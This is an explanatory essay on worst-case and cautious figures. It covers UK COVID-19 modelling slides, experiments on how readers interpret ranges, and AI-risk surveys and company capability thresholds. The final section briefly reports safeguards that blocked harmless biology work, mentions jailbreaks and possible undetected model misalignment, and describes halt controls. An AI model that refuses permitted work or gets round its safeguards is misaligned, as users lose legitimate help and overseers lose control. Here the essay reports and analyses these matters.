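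Vallance told the MPs that the early parts of two curves were about right and the other two were too high, and agreed that "data trumps models". But he would not call the highest curve discredited, because it showed a plausible scenario, not a forecast. This defence works for December but not for the first few weeks. SPI-M-O's own paper explained that infections that have already happened determine much of what follows over the next three weeks, so neither the new tiers nor the lockdown could account for such a large gap by the start of November. At least one model had the wrong starting point, and anyone could have seen this before the press conference by comparing it with the daily death count.

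The actual peak is a much weaker test. Deaths in England rose above 1,000 a day in January 2021, after the November lockdown, further restrictions and the arrival of a more transmissible variant. The modellers had assumed no new measures and no new variant, so the January figure doesn't show what would have happened under their assumptions. Whitty said a reasonable worst case was for deciding whether to act, and added, "We are going to stop this happening." If the government does stop it, there will be fewer deaths than in the scenario, even if the scenario was sound.

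Vallance repeatedly told the MPs that the important slides were the projections for the next six weeks, which had tracked the epidemic well over the previous month. If nothing changed, hospital admissions would pass their first-wave peak towards the end of November, and deaths might reach their first-wave peak in mid-December. Jeremy Hunt, a former health secretary, found the sequence of slides confusing. One showed deaths at two to four times the first-wave peak, and the next showed hospital admissions only about 25% above their first-wave peak.

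Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, thought the graph would have frightened many people, whatever caveats came with it. Vallance said the aim was to be open, not to frighten people, and that he regretted it if the explanation had not been clear. Whitty, speaking only for himself, told the committee he had never used anything beyond six weeks in advice to ministers on the issue. Hunt asked why a graph that was not reliable enough for ministers was reliable enough for the public. Vallance replied that the prime minister had seen it too.

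The advisers had a stronger argument from hospital numbers, which did not depend on the slide. Whitty said English hospitals had 536 COVID-19 patients on 7 September, over 2,500 at the beginning of October and more than 10,000 on the day of the hearing. The number had doubled about every two weeks, and two more doublings would bring it to 40,000 by early December. Clark countered that positive tests in Liverpool had fallen by almost half since the strictest tier began there. Whitty replied that the fall was mostly among young adults, and that infections had not reliably started to fall in older people, who were much more likely to need a hospital bed.

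The choice of number mattered for the decision. Clark noted that the NHS had coped with the spring peak, so ministers would have more options if they faced 1,000 deaths a day than if they faced 4,000. Whitty agreed that the difference was material, thought the true figure would probably be below the top curve, and called a return to April's level "entirely realistic". An MP could reasonably have supported the lockdown because of that possible return, but one who supported it because of the 4,000 figure was relying on the least credible curve on the chart.

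MPs also had little chance to check the models. When Griffith asked whether the assumptions were public before the vote, Vallance said only that they would be published "very soon". On 5 November the statistics regulator criticised the government for using figures in public without promptly releasing the information behind them, and warned that this could confuse people and undermine confidence.

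The modellers could fairly say that they had labelled their work correctly. SPI-M-O stated that the curves were "not precise predictions of what is going to happen", explained why they differed, and recommended the six-week projections for understanding the near future. It was also reasonable for its members to consider a bad winter, because the epidemic had just exceeded the previous worst case. In September, Vallance had shown the public a simpler scenario in which infections kept doubling, leading to 50,000 cases a day and later 200 deaths a day. Critics called that scaremongering too, but Vallance told the MPs that the actual numbers had been very close to it.

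### What the Inquiry found about scenarios and forecasts

Hallett concludes that ministers did not understand the difference between forecasts and scenarios. A forecast estimates what will happen, such as how many cases there will be next week, while a scenario estimates what would happen under a given condition, such as how many patients would need intensive care if the government introduced new measures next month. Whitty told the Inquiry that the scientists had not presented scenarios as predictions, but that people often interpreted them that way.

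The winter curves are Hallett's main example. The government used draft worst cases as part of its public justification for the second lockdown, although the modellers had written caveats warning against such use. When events did not match the figures, the press and some politicians attacked the modellers. Ferguson described a wider narrative in which critics called modellers "relentlessly over-pessimistic doom-mongers".

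Better explanation helped, but misunderstandings persisted throughout the pandemic. SPI-M-O wrote guides to epidemiological concepts for ministers, its executive co-chair briefed journalists, and two of its members joined the government's COVID-19 taskforce part-time. Matthew Keeling, a modeller at the University of Warwick, said politicians often asked questions that no model could answer, while modellers struggled to convey the uncertainties. Andrew Morris, who chaired the Scottish Government's advisory group, observed that governments often prefer "a single best prediction". Ministers who want a forecast but have only a scenario may well treat the scenario as a forecast.

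Hallett proposes that officials and ministers take a short training module on scientific and modelling concepts at the start of an emergency. This would probably help with terms such as "doubling time", which, according to Vallance's notes, the prime minister struggled with in July 2020. The training seems less likely to have prevented the trouble with the slide, because the scientists who showed it already understood the difference between a scenario and a forecast.

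The Inquiry then made a similar mistake in its own summary. It wrote that modelling had "established" that a lockdown a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation objected to this wording (*Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*). The summary overstated how certain the figure was. It also misdescribed the scenario, because the model, as Ferguson confirmed, had brought forward both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the compulsory lockdown by a week.

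In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was "too definitive" and promised stronger checks on summaries. Connah pointed out that the main report used more careful language, with "estimated" and "could have", and that the conclusion about the lockdown's timing rested on the evidence as a whole. Whoever condensed the 800 pages into a few left out the assumptions and the uncertainty. Ministers are far more likely to read a summary than the full report, so a scenario's conditions need to be in the same sentence as its number.

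The UK Government (2026) responded to the second report on 25 March. It broadly agreed with the 19 numbered recommendations and passed the other findings to policy teams. Hallett's training proposal was in the body of the report, not among the numbered recommendations. The government answered the recommendation to publish technical advice by pointing to 2024 guidance, which says officials will publish SAGE's papers and minutes "as and when appropriate". It said officials would try to publish as soon as practicable, but that the government of the day must weigh the risks of releasing advice in a new kind of emergency. Ministers could therefore still show a striking graph before anyone outside government can examine its assumptions.

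### Faults in the convention and faults in its use

The convention's most serious fault is the lack of a fixed rule on whether to assume countermeasures. Hallett describes a reasonable worst case as the worst that could realistically happen without them. The influenza scenario fitted that description, but the SARS-like one did not, and the winter scenarios assumed the measures in place in early October but no later ones. The government's definition does not mention countermeasures. Readers in February 2020 could tell from the name only that 80% was a bad outcome, when they needed to know that it was the likely result of doing nothing.

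The lack of a tail level made this worse. If the scenario had included one, ministers could have seen in February that it was close to the middle of the range of outcomes if nobody acted, and in October that the epidemic had exceeded a figure it should rarely reach. The convention also let planners publish a single scenario for all pandemics, though it did not require them to choose influenza.

People were at fault for other decisions, which the convention did not require. They based a worst case on a single outbreak after experts had declined to estimate anything larger, and they claimed there was a national plan that nobody can find. The government also showed the public draft curves from models that were nearly two weeks old, including one that the death count had already contradicted.

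The October press conference also shows that a central estimate and a cautious figure need to be easy to compare, as well as shown together. The slides gave deaths over the whole winter and then hospital admissions over six weeks. A clearer slide would have used one quantity and one period. The figures Vallance and SPI-M-O gave would have supported this wording: "If nothing changes, deaths may reach the spring peak of about 1,000 a day by mid-December. In a bad winter with no new measures, they could reach about 2,000 a day that month."

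## How readers interpret a cautious figure

The October 2020 slide carried a caveat, but many people still took its highest curve for a forecast. To test whether a clearer label or a central estimate would have helped, researchers can show different versions of the same figure to randomly chosen groups and compare what each group understands, a comparison that one press conference can't provide.

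Suppose the finance director reads that storm damage has a mean of £138,000 and a 95% quantile of £373,000. The director might anchor on the higher figure, overestimate the expected cost and budget £200,000. A different director might dismiss the higher figure as too unlikely to matter and keep no reserve. Whoever reports to the board might quote £373,000 without saying that it is the 95% quantile. The experimental evidence is strongest for anchoring and mostly indirect for dismissal and omitted labels.

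### The pull of the high number

Joslyn, Savelli and Nadav-Greenberg tested worst-case weather forecasts in four studies, reported in *Reducing Probabilistic Weather Forecasts to the Worst-Case Scenario* (2011). Undergraduates made decisions that depended on high winds or low temperatures. Some saw only the bad end of an 80% interval, the range that should contain the outcome four times in five. For wind speed, the bad end is the 90% quantile, which is as cautious as the National Hurricane Center's flood map. Others saw both ends of the interval or no range.

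The students who saw only the bad end misjudged the coming weather more than either of the other groups, and their estimates leaned towards the worst case. A cautious figure without the rest of the distribution can therefore leave readers worse informed than an ordinary forecast. Showing the mild end as well reduced the distortion, presumably because it gave readers a number at the other end of the range.

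People also lean towards the worse of two expert opinions. Viscusi (1997), in *Alarmist Decisions with Divergent Risk Information*, surveyed people about environmental risks on which two sources disagreed, and found that they gave "inordinate weight" to the higher assessment. They did so whether the information came from government or industry, so distrust of industry can't explain it. In an earlier survey that used this kind of question, 646 adults in Greensboro, North Carolina, imagined moving to an area for which two studies gave different risks of nerve disease or lymph cancer. If two equally credible studies put the risk at 50 and 150 in a million, a respondent should estimate about 100. One who answers 130 has given the higher study 80% of the weight.

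Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1999), in *Smoking Status and Public Responses to Ambiguous Scientific Risk Evidence*, found the same tendency to lean towards the higher figure, particularly when experts disagreed. Smokers put less weight on the higher figure than non-smokers did.

Viscusi's respondents saw rival estimates of one risk, but a central estimate and a cautious figure are two points on one distribution. Readers who treat them as rival estimates will misjudge the risk. If the central estimate is the mean, £138,000, the director already has the expected cost of storm damage and should give the £373,000 no weight. Giving it a quarter of the weight produces about £197,000, which is 43% too high. If the central estimate is the median, £100,000, the director should adjust upward, and giving the 95% quantile 14% of the weight yields the mean. Readers can't know how much to adjust unless the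 publisher says which kind of central estimate it has reported.

An alarming first figure can also keep influencing people after it has been corrected. *Weather Warning Uncertainty* describes two experiments in which people watched a series of videos about an approaching hurricane, with warnings of different strengths in different orders. Those who saw a category 5 warning, the most severe, at any point generally overestimated the threat, even if a later warning downgraded the storm. How much they overestimated it depended on the judgement they had to make. If readers respond to planning figures in the same way, cutting the swine flu figure from 65,000 deaths to 1,000 will not have fully undone the effect of the first headlines.

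Adding a best case may not give readers a balanced view either. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports two experiments on forecasts of product demand and a stock market index. When forecasters were told to assume one scenario, also seeing the opposite one changed their forecasts, although the paper starts from the principle that it should not. The contrast made the two scenarios seem further apart. A best case is a poor substitute for a central estimate, because the reader still has to guess what lies between the extremes.

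### Labels on charts and labels in sentences

The most direct test of a label beside a central estimate also comes from weather forecasting. Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, describe an experiment in which people saw a bracket marking an 80% interval for the next day's high temperature and another for the night's low. The best forecast was in the middle of each bracket, and a prominent key explained every number. Even so, 36% of participants mistook the cautious figures for the forecast, reading the upper end as the daytime high and the lower end as the nighttime low.

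Joslyn and Savelli tried to prevent the mistake by redrawing the chart. They used broken lines and blurred ends, turned the bracket round, and moved the key inside the forecast, but participants kept making the mistake at about the same rate. In another version, they removed the two ends and printed the best forecast with a plus-or-minus sign and the expected error. Some participants still made the mistake, although they had to do a calculation to get the wrong answer. When the researchers dropped the graphic and gave the same information in words and numbers, 94% of readers identified the forecast correctly.

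Readers were probably more likely to make this mistake with the weather charts than with most charts. Weather websites often show the day's high and low together, so participants expected to see them, and Joslyn and Savelli think many decided what the picture meant before reading the key. Readers would not have the same expectation of a chart of storm costs. But newspapers often print epidemic forecasts as curves, and a reader used to these may well mistake a worst-case curve for another forecast. The misreading led participants to make worse decisions about issuing heat or freeze warnings, although those who saw the bracket did about as well overall as those who read the text.

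People can use probabilities well when they understand what the numbers represent. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes an experiment by Roulston and colleagues in which untrained participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Those who saw the probability of freezing beside the forecast temperature made better decisions than those who saw the temperature alone. This supports reporting more of the distribution, provided readers can tell the numbers apart.

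### Whether a range costs trust

Some publishers leave out ranges because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this concern in four online experiments with 4,249 people. Participants read short texts on subjects such as unemployment, migration and the number of tigers in India. One group read, for example, that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. A second group also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

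Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with COVID-19 figures in the spring of 2020. Their first study, run in 12 countries, used a single statistic, that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, with a range from 10% to 34%. In the second, British adults read either the current number of deaths a day or a projection for the coming week. The table shows how each kind of statement changed trust in the number, compared with giving the number alone. Changes are measured in standard deviations of readers' answers, and psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

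| Experiment | Participants | Effect of a numerical range | Effect of a vague statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, four experiments pooled | 4,249 in all | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | 10,519 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Kerr and colleagues, UK deaths | 2,309 | +0.07 (not significant) | −0.25 |

Giving a range therefore reduces trust in the number only slightly, if at all. It had no significant effect on trust in the people who produced the number in either of Kerr and colleagues' studies, and the pooled effect in the earlier experiments was only −0.03. Saying "there is some uncertainty" reduces trust more, probably because it warns readers without telling them how wrong the number might be. A publisher who has worked out a range loses more trust by replacing it with a general caveat than by reporting it.

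Most of these ranges were narrow, and none was a worst case. The unemployment range ended about 5% above the estimate, while the 95% quantile for storm damage is 2.7 times the mean. The projection of COVID-19 deaths comes closer to a worst case, with an upper end 1.8 times the central figure. Participants read that the UK should expect about 591 deaths a day, and one group also read "range between 371 and 1081". Kerr and colleagues found that this group trusted the projection as much as the group with the single number did. It also rated the projection no more uncertain, perhaps because everyone already knew that epidemic forecasts are uncertain. The questions were about trust and certainty, so the study can't show whether seeing 1,081 raised the number of deaths people expected.

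In a less reassuring experiment cited by Kerr and colleagues, people who saw future COVID-19 deaths as a range instead of a single number expressed less trust in scientists generally. This result may differ from the others because trust in scientists generally is a broader question than trust in the people behind one projection. Even so, giving a range may sometimes reduce trust.

Jon Krosnick, a communication professor at Stanford University, and colleagues showed a representative sample of Americans a prediction of sea level rise. Stanford News (2019) reports that people trusted the scientists more when the prediction included both a best case and a worst case. In the version that PreventionWeb reproduces, the share of readers with high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher among those also told that the sea might rise by as little as 1 foot or as much as 7 feet than among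 those who read only the most likely rise. Adding the worst case alone produced no such gain.

*Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* reports that the gain disappeared when readers also learned that storm surges would cause further damage that nobody could predict. A cautious figure always depends on assumptions, and the public may trust it less after reading them. It is still better to state them, because readers who trust a 95% quantile only because nobody told them what it leaves out are trusting it too much.

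### Treating the worst case as remote

Other experiments suggest the opposite of anchoring. In *The Best-Case Heuristic*, Sjåstad and Van Bavel (2023) ran four experiments in which 2,900 Americans gave a realistic, best-case or worst-case prediction of their own futures in relationships, politics and the pandemic. The realistic predictions were much closer to the best cases than to the worst, as if people had largely ignored what might go wrong.

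These participants invented their own worst cases, while Joslyn's students read a number from a forecaster, which may be why the results differ. Readers shift their own estimates toward a published number, but they easily leave out a possibility they have to imagine for themselves. If this explanation is right, publishing a cautious figure should help against unfounded optimism, though it would also cause some anchoring.

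People may not act on a published warning, however. LeClerc reviews evidence that people sometimes treat a probability near zero as no risk. They may also discount a warning because they believe the forecaster has exaggerated, which is how Nichols and Zeckhauser expected policy makers to treat inflated cancer estimates. In September 2008, 40% of residents on the American Gulf coast did not comply with mandatory orders to evacuate before Hurricane Ike, despite warnings of "certain death". This shows that an extreme warning can fail, but not that residents thought the danger was remote, since some may have had nowhere to go or no way to get there.

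Cautious figures are particularly at risk of being dismissed, because a reader who mistakes a 95% quantile for a forecast will count nineteen false alarms in every twenty outcomes. LeClerc found mixed evidence in earlier research on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings. Joslyn and Savelli report that giving a numerical probability counteracted some of the damage from false alarms in their own laboratory's experiments. A reader who knows that the figure should be too high nineteen times in twenty has less reason to feel misled.

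Readers may also respond differently to a probability stated as a frequency than to one stated as a percentage. LeClerc describes a study in which clinicians judged a psychiatric patient more likely to become violent when they read that 10 out of 100 similar patients would do so than when they read that he had a 10% chance. "One year in twenty" may therefore hold a finance director's attention better than "a 5% chance", although it could make the director overestimate the danger.

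"Reasonable worst case" gives readers no number in either form, which may have made the 80% scenario of early 2020 easier to dismiss.

### How the label gets lost

In the unemployment experiments, van der Bles and colleagues also found that when they added only the word "estimated" to a figure, readers thought it no more uncertain than the bare number. Adding "around" had the same result. A label has to be more explicit than this, and readers may overlook "prudent" or "high-end" just as easily, though the experiments didn't test those words.

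Readers also paid little attention to the size of a range. In one of the experiments, one group saw a range half as wide as the original and another saw one twice as wide. With nothing to compare their range with, the two groups rated the number about equally uncertain. A director who reads "mean 138, 95% quantile 373" might likewise miss that the gap is unusually wide unless someone adds that last year's figures were 138 and 210.

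Journalists usually leave out the range. On 15 October 2019, van der Bles and colleagues ran an experiment on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of an article on unemployment answered questions about it. Some read that the rate had risen to 3.9%, and others that it had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The range made readers regard the figure as slightly less certain, with an effect of 0.19, but did not reduce their trust in the number, the statisticians or the journalist. The result suggests that editors risk little by printing ranges.

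People who summarise a distribution may also pick out its extremes. In four experiments, Juanchich and Sirota showed participants a distribution of possible sea-level rises and asked them to complete a prediction, such as one about what was "unlikely", by choosing a rise. A majority chose an extreme outcome, whatever they believed about climate change. Someone summarising a risk assessment for a newspaper or a minister has a similar task, and may choose the highest number because it is the most striking.

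These experiments separately cover wording, editing and retelling, but none follows one figure from a technical report to a headline and then to a speech. The best evidence that labels disappear along the way is still historical, such as the swine flu headlines. A publisher can make this less likely by putting the label in the phrase people will repeat. "A one-in-twenty-year cost of £373,000" is harder to repeat as a forecast than "£373,000" with a footnote about quantiles.

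### From laypeople to officials

Most participants in these studies were students or members of the public who spent a few minutes on a question with no consequences. Officials have more time and practice, and they can call whoever produced the number. But professionals make some of the same mistakes, even in their own field.

Joslyn and Savelli cite a study in which professional weather forecasters saw a map where deeper colours meant a higher chance of rain. A third of them thought deeper colours meant more rain. In another study, expert users from emergency management, farming, water and energy saw a map of temperature outlooks where grey marked a probability of near-normal temperatures. Almost half read grey simply as a forecast of normal temperatures. Emergency managers have also mistaken the cone that shows where a hurricane might go for the size of the storm.

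Anchoring affects professionals as well. When researchers gave 191 Iowa physicians an irrelevant number before asking them to estimate the chance that a patient had a blood clot in the lung, the average estimate was 23% after a low number and 53% after a high one. The two groups' treatment choices did not differ, though. Doctors' routines for handling a suspected clot may have protected patients from the distorted estimates, but ministers facing a new disease have no such routines.

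Severity can distort how professionals judge likelihood, too. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* reports this effect among weather forecasters in Southeast Asia, who seemed unaware of it. The effect also appeared when they assigned numerical probabilities to other people's warnings on a risk matrix, the kind of chart that the UK's National Risk Register uses. Even an experienced reader of the register may therefore let a scenario's impact affect how likely they judge it to be.

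Officials therefore probably anchor on cautious figures and misread labels too, though perhaps less often than students do. The findings on trust apply less well to officials, because participants rated statisticians they had never met, whereas a minister's trust in an adviser depends on months of meetings and on whether earlier advice proved right. Dismissal is the hardest of the three to predict, because officials may have to find money for a worst case if they accept it and answer to an inquiry if they ignore it.

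Experience should help most where officials see many outcomes. A bank supervisor who reviews backtests soon learns that losses sometimes exceed VaR. But a health minister may see only one pandemic scenario in a career, and so could not have learned from earlier ones what "reasonable worst case" means.

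## Cautious figures now used about AI risk

No one can count AI catastrophes the way bank supervisors count trading losses, so published figures for AI risk come mostly from expert surveys and companies' tests of their own models. Many look cautious because they are high or concern terrible events. Few come with all five items on the first section's checklist: the quantity, the tail level, the assumptions, the central estimate and the decision the figure serves.

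### Two surveys with very different numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. One question asked for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Respondents answered for a world of slow progress, in which AI is a capable assistant, and for one of rapid progress, in which by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. These are the median expert's answers:

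| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute says in summary that rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely. That fits the figures for 2050 and 2100, but the figure for 2030 rises more than twelvefold.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report much higher numbers in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an MIT study. They surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025, and showed them one another's anonymous answers between rounds. The experts rated 24 areas of risk, each covering only the areas they knew about. In 18 of the 24, their average probability of catastrophic harm within five years was at least 10%, assuming nobody adds new safeguards against AI risks. They also gave probabilities for a world in which governments and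 organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

| Area of risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Much of the gap between the 1% in one survey and the 21.5% in the other comes from differences in the questions, so the two figures don't show that experts disagree twentyfold about the same danger.

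### Where the gap comes from

A tenth of the world's population is about 800 million people, whereas the MIT study counted harm as catastrophic if it killed more than 1 million people or cost more than $100 billion. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its own panel about a low threshold, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying these probabilities gives about 16% by 2031, which is within the range of the MIT answers.

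The MIT definition also covered much more than deaths and money. MIT FutureTech, the research group that hosts the results, lists ten kinds of harm, and the experts were to judge by whichever was worst. Both a "total surveillance state" and a global breakdown of truth and trust counted as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these harms may not be equivalent, and that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

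The harm could also add up over many events, because the question was about how likely each level of harm was "over the next 5 years". The FBI reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, so five such years would cost about $100 billion. An expert who attributed most of that crime to AI could call the harm catastrophic without expecting a disaster.

The two surveys also use different averages. Suppose seven experts out of ten put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and the other three put it at 50%. The median is 1% and the mean is 15.7%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians, while Saeri and colleagues report means and found that their experts disagreed sharply about catastrophic outcomes. Both averages are valid, but a minister who finds all ten experts equally credible should act on the mean, 15.7%. The median describes a typical expert and would stay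 at 1% even if the three pessimists said 90%.

The answer format may have raised the MIT figures further. Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert with no idea how bad the harm would be might give each level 20 points, which is close to the highest averages in the study.

The choice of experts probably mattered too. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. But on the question about 50 deaths or $100 billion, the median superforecaster gave a higher probability, 70% compared with the experts' 62%.

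The probabilities for the 18 areas should not be combined as if the risks were independent, because the areas overlap. An AI system that helped somebody make a biological weapon, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability, and they caution readers against inferring that it is high.

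### Whether either survey gives a cautious figure

Both surveys give central estimates of the chance of something extreme. If the experts' best guess is that a terrible event has a 1% chance of happening, then 1% is a central estimate, not a cautious figure. Respondents estimated the probability of a specified harm, as Britain's National Risk Register does, whereas VaR gives the loss at a chosen probability.

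The figures in the Forecasting Research Institute's rapid-progress column come closest to being cautious, because the scenario itself could make them so, as it does for the banks' stressed expected shortfall. They would be cautious only for a reader who thinks progress will probably be slower. A single central estimate also requires the probability of each scenario. If rapid progress had a 30% chance and slow progress 70%, with nothing in between, the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 would be 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 1%, or 2.2%. Quoting "10% by 2100" without mentioning rapid progress leaves out the assumption that accounts for most of the figure.

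The MIT figures come with intervals whose upper ends a reader could easily mistake for cautious figures. For dangerous capabilities, the average is 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. With ten times as many experts, it would shrink to about a third of its width even if they disagreed just as much, so its upper end is not a high estimate of the danger. A figure above nine in ten of the experts' estimates would better indicate how high a credible estimate might be.

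The best cautious figure in either survey is for cybercrime losses reported to the FBI. If AI progress is rapid, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects these losses to be $70 billion in 2031, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. This forecast includes the quantity, the tail level (the 75th percentile), the main assumption and the central estimate, and omits only the decision it is meant to inform. Anyone will be able to check it against the FBI's total for 2031.

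### Treating a model as dangerous

AI companies publish another kind of cautious statement. They define thresholds for dangerous abilities, test each new model against them, and promise stronger safeguards for a model that reaches one. Tests seldom show conclusively whether a model has reached a threshold, so a company has to decide what to do when it is unsure.

Anthropic applied stronger protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not concluded that the model needed them, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out. This kind of decision works like a cautious figure with only two possible values. Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. Their best guess is that it has not, but a company that wants to be 95% sure before answering "no" must still treat the model as having crossed it, because the 95% quantile of their estimate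 of its ability lies above the threshold.

The appropriate tail level for a cautious figure depends on how much harm comes from too much caution and how much from too little. If safeguards reduce usefulness by 1 unit whether or not they are needed, and prevent 50 units of harm when they are, they are worth having once the chance that they are needed exceeds 2%.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the testing report published with the model in September, Anthropic writes that it will "treat" the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which relate to making known chemical or biological weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which relate to novel ones. "Treat" is precautionary wording, because it describes what Anthropic will do and leaves open whether the company thinks the model probably has the capability or only that it might. Three weeks earlier, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude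 Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had used "judge" for the same threshold, which sounds like a statement of belief. Yet it found only modest differences between the two models across its biological and chemical tests.

The CB-1 ruling does well on the checklist's "use" item because it determines which safeguards the model gets, but it has no stated tail level and no central estimate. A journalist who changed "treated as having" to "found to have" would repeat the mistake of the newspapers that reported the swine flu planning figure as a forecast.

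Anthropic argued from evidence that Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2. The model had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, and these limit how far it can replace scarce human experts. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on that model's system card, quotes some of the results. In one exercise, teams used Mythos 5.2 on a difficult scientific task involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

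Mowshowitz agrees with the ruling but reasonably asks what number would have changed it. If 15 days is not enough, a reader can't tell whether 30 would be, or whether the feasibility score matters more. A structural engineer knows the required strength before anyone tests the concrete. Without a similar cut-off set in advance, outsiders can't tell a cautious ruling from a lenient one, or notice if the standard changes from one model to the next.

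### An estimate just below the line

Anthropic also asks whether AI is dramatically speeding up its own research, because a company whose models improve their successors could lose the time it needs to check the new models. For Opus 5.5, it reported that its internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later used inside information to make its own estimate, which Mowshowitz summarises as an acceleration of about 1.9 times, and potentially as much as 3.

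If the test is doubling, the central estimate is just below it and the high estimate is well above it. Anthropic ruled that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold, and Mowshowitz objects. The two measures may not match exactly, depending on what counts as sustained and as attributable to AI. But a company that applied the "cannot rule it out" standard of 2025 to these numbers would find it hard to say that the threshold had not been crossed. It would also need to know whether the high estimate of 3 is a 75th or 99th percentile.

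METR's other reviews can't settle the question. METR (2026) said its work on Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. After testing Mythos 5.2 in September, METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, which is a much higher bar than doubling the pace.

Anthropic can also change its thresholds. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to the thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons. Definitions may have good reason to change as knowledge improves, but Anthropic writes its own, as Shell did when it wrote the instructions for what counted as "proved" oil. A reader who compares rulings from before and after August needs both versions of the definition.

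In the same report, Anthropic grades many of its claims in words. For example, it thinks its models are "very unlikely" to have severe and pervasive misalignment (aims their developers did not intend) that it doesn't know about. It grades one of the supporting claims only "somewhat unlikely". Words like these need published probability ranges, such as those British intelligence analysts use.

A risk label can also change either because the best guess has changed or because confidence in that guess has. In July Anthropic called the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 "very low", and by September its overall assessment was "low". According to the Mythos 5.1 card, the increase was due to uncertainty. Someone who saw only the two labels could not have told which reason applied, but a central estimate and a high estimate would have shown it.

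### OpenAI's "might" and the price of caution

OpenAI separated possibility from belief more clearly in its statements about its model Astra. It first announced that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. On 1 September 2026, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the company believed Astra had reached that level. A model at this level, given the right tools, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Readers could see the ruling change from a precaution to a best guess, though neither statement gave a probability.

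The early warning mattered because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model at the High level, but during development for one at the Critical level. A company that waited until it was sure a model had reached the Critical level might already have trained it without those safeguards.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, is mostly about precautions of this kind. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and it can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These precautions add safety margins to the company's actions without changing its estimates of danger, as Nichols and Zeckhauser recommended for chemicals. The 35 seconds is itself a cautious figure if it is a limit that halts should rarely exceed. An engineer using it would want to know how often halts are expected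 to exceed it and how long a typical halt takes.

OpenAI also wants companies to write "safety cases", structured arguments from evidence that a risk is acceptable, before they continue certain training runs. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. A safety case would be well suited to reporting a tail level beside a central estimate.

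Cautious safeguards can also block harmless work. At the launch of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic described its safeguards as tuned conservatively and said they would interrupt fewer than 5% of sessions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% because too many had stopped harmless work, but continued to bar work such as virology and toxicology. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic announced a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, while it works to reduce false alarms. With this label, Anthropic is unusually candid about its caution and the reason for it, but the label doesn't specify how wide the margin is.

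### Safety margins in the EU's code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign its safety and security chapter to set criteria for deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable, and to include a safety margin when they apply them. The margin must allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests did not bring out its full ability, and that people get round the safeguards. The code does not set a size for the margin and requires only that it suit the risk.

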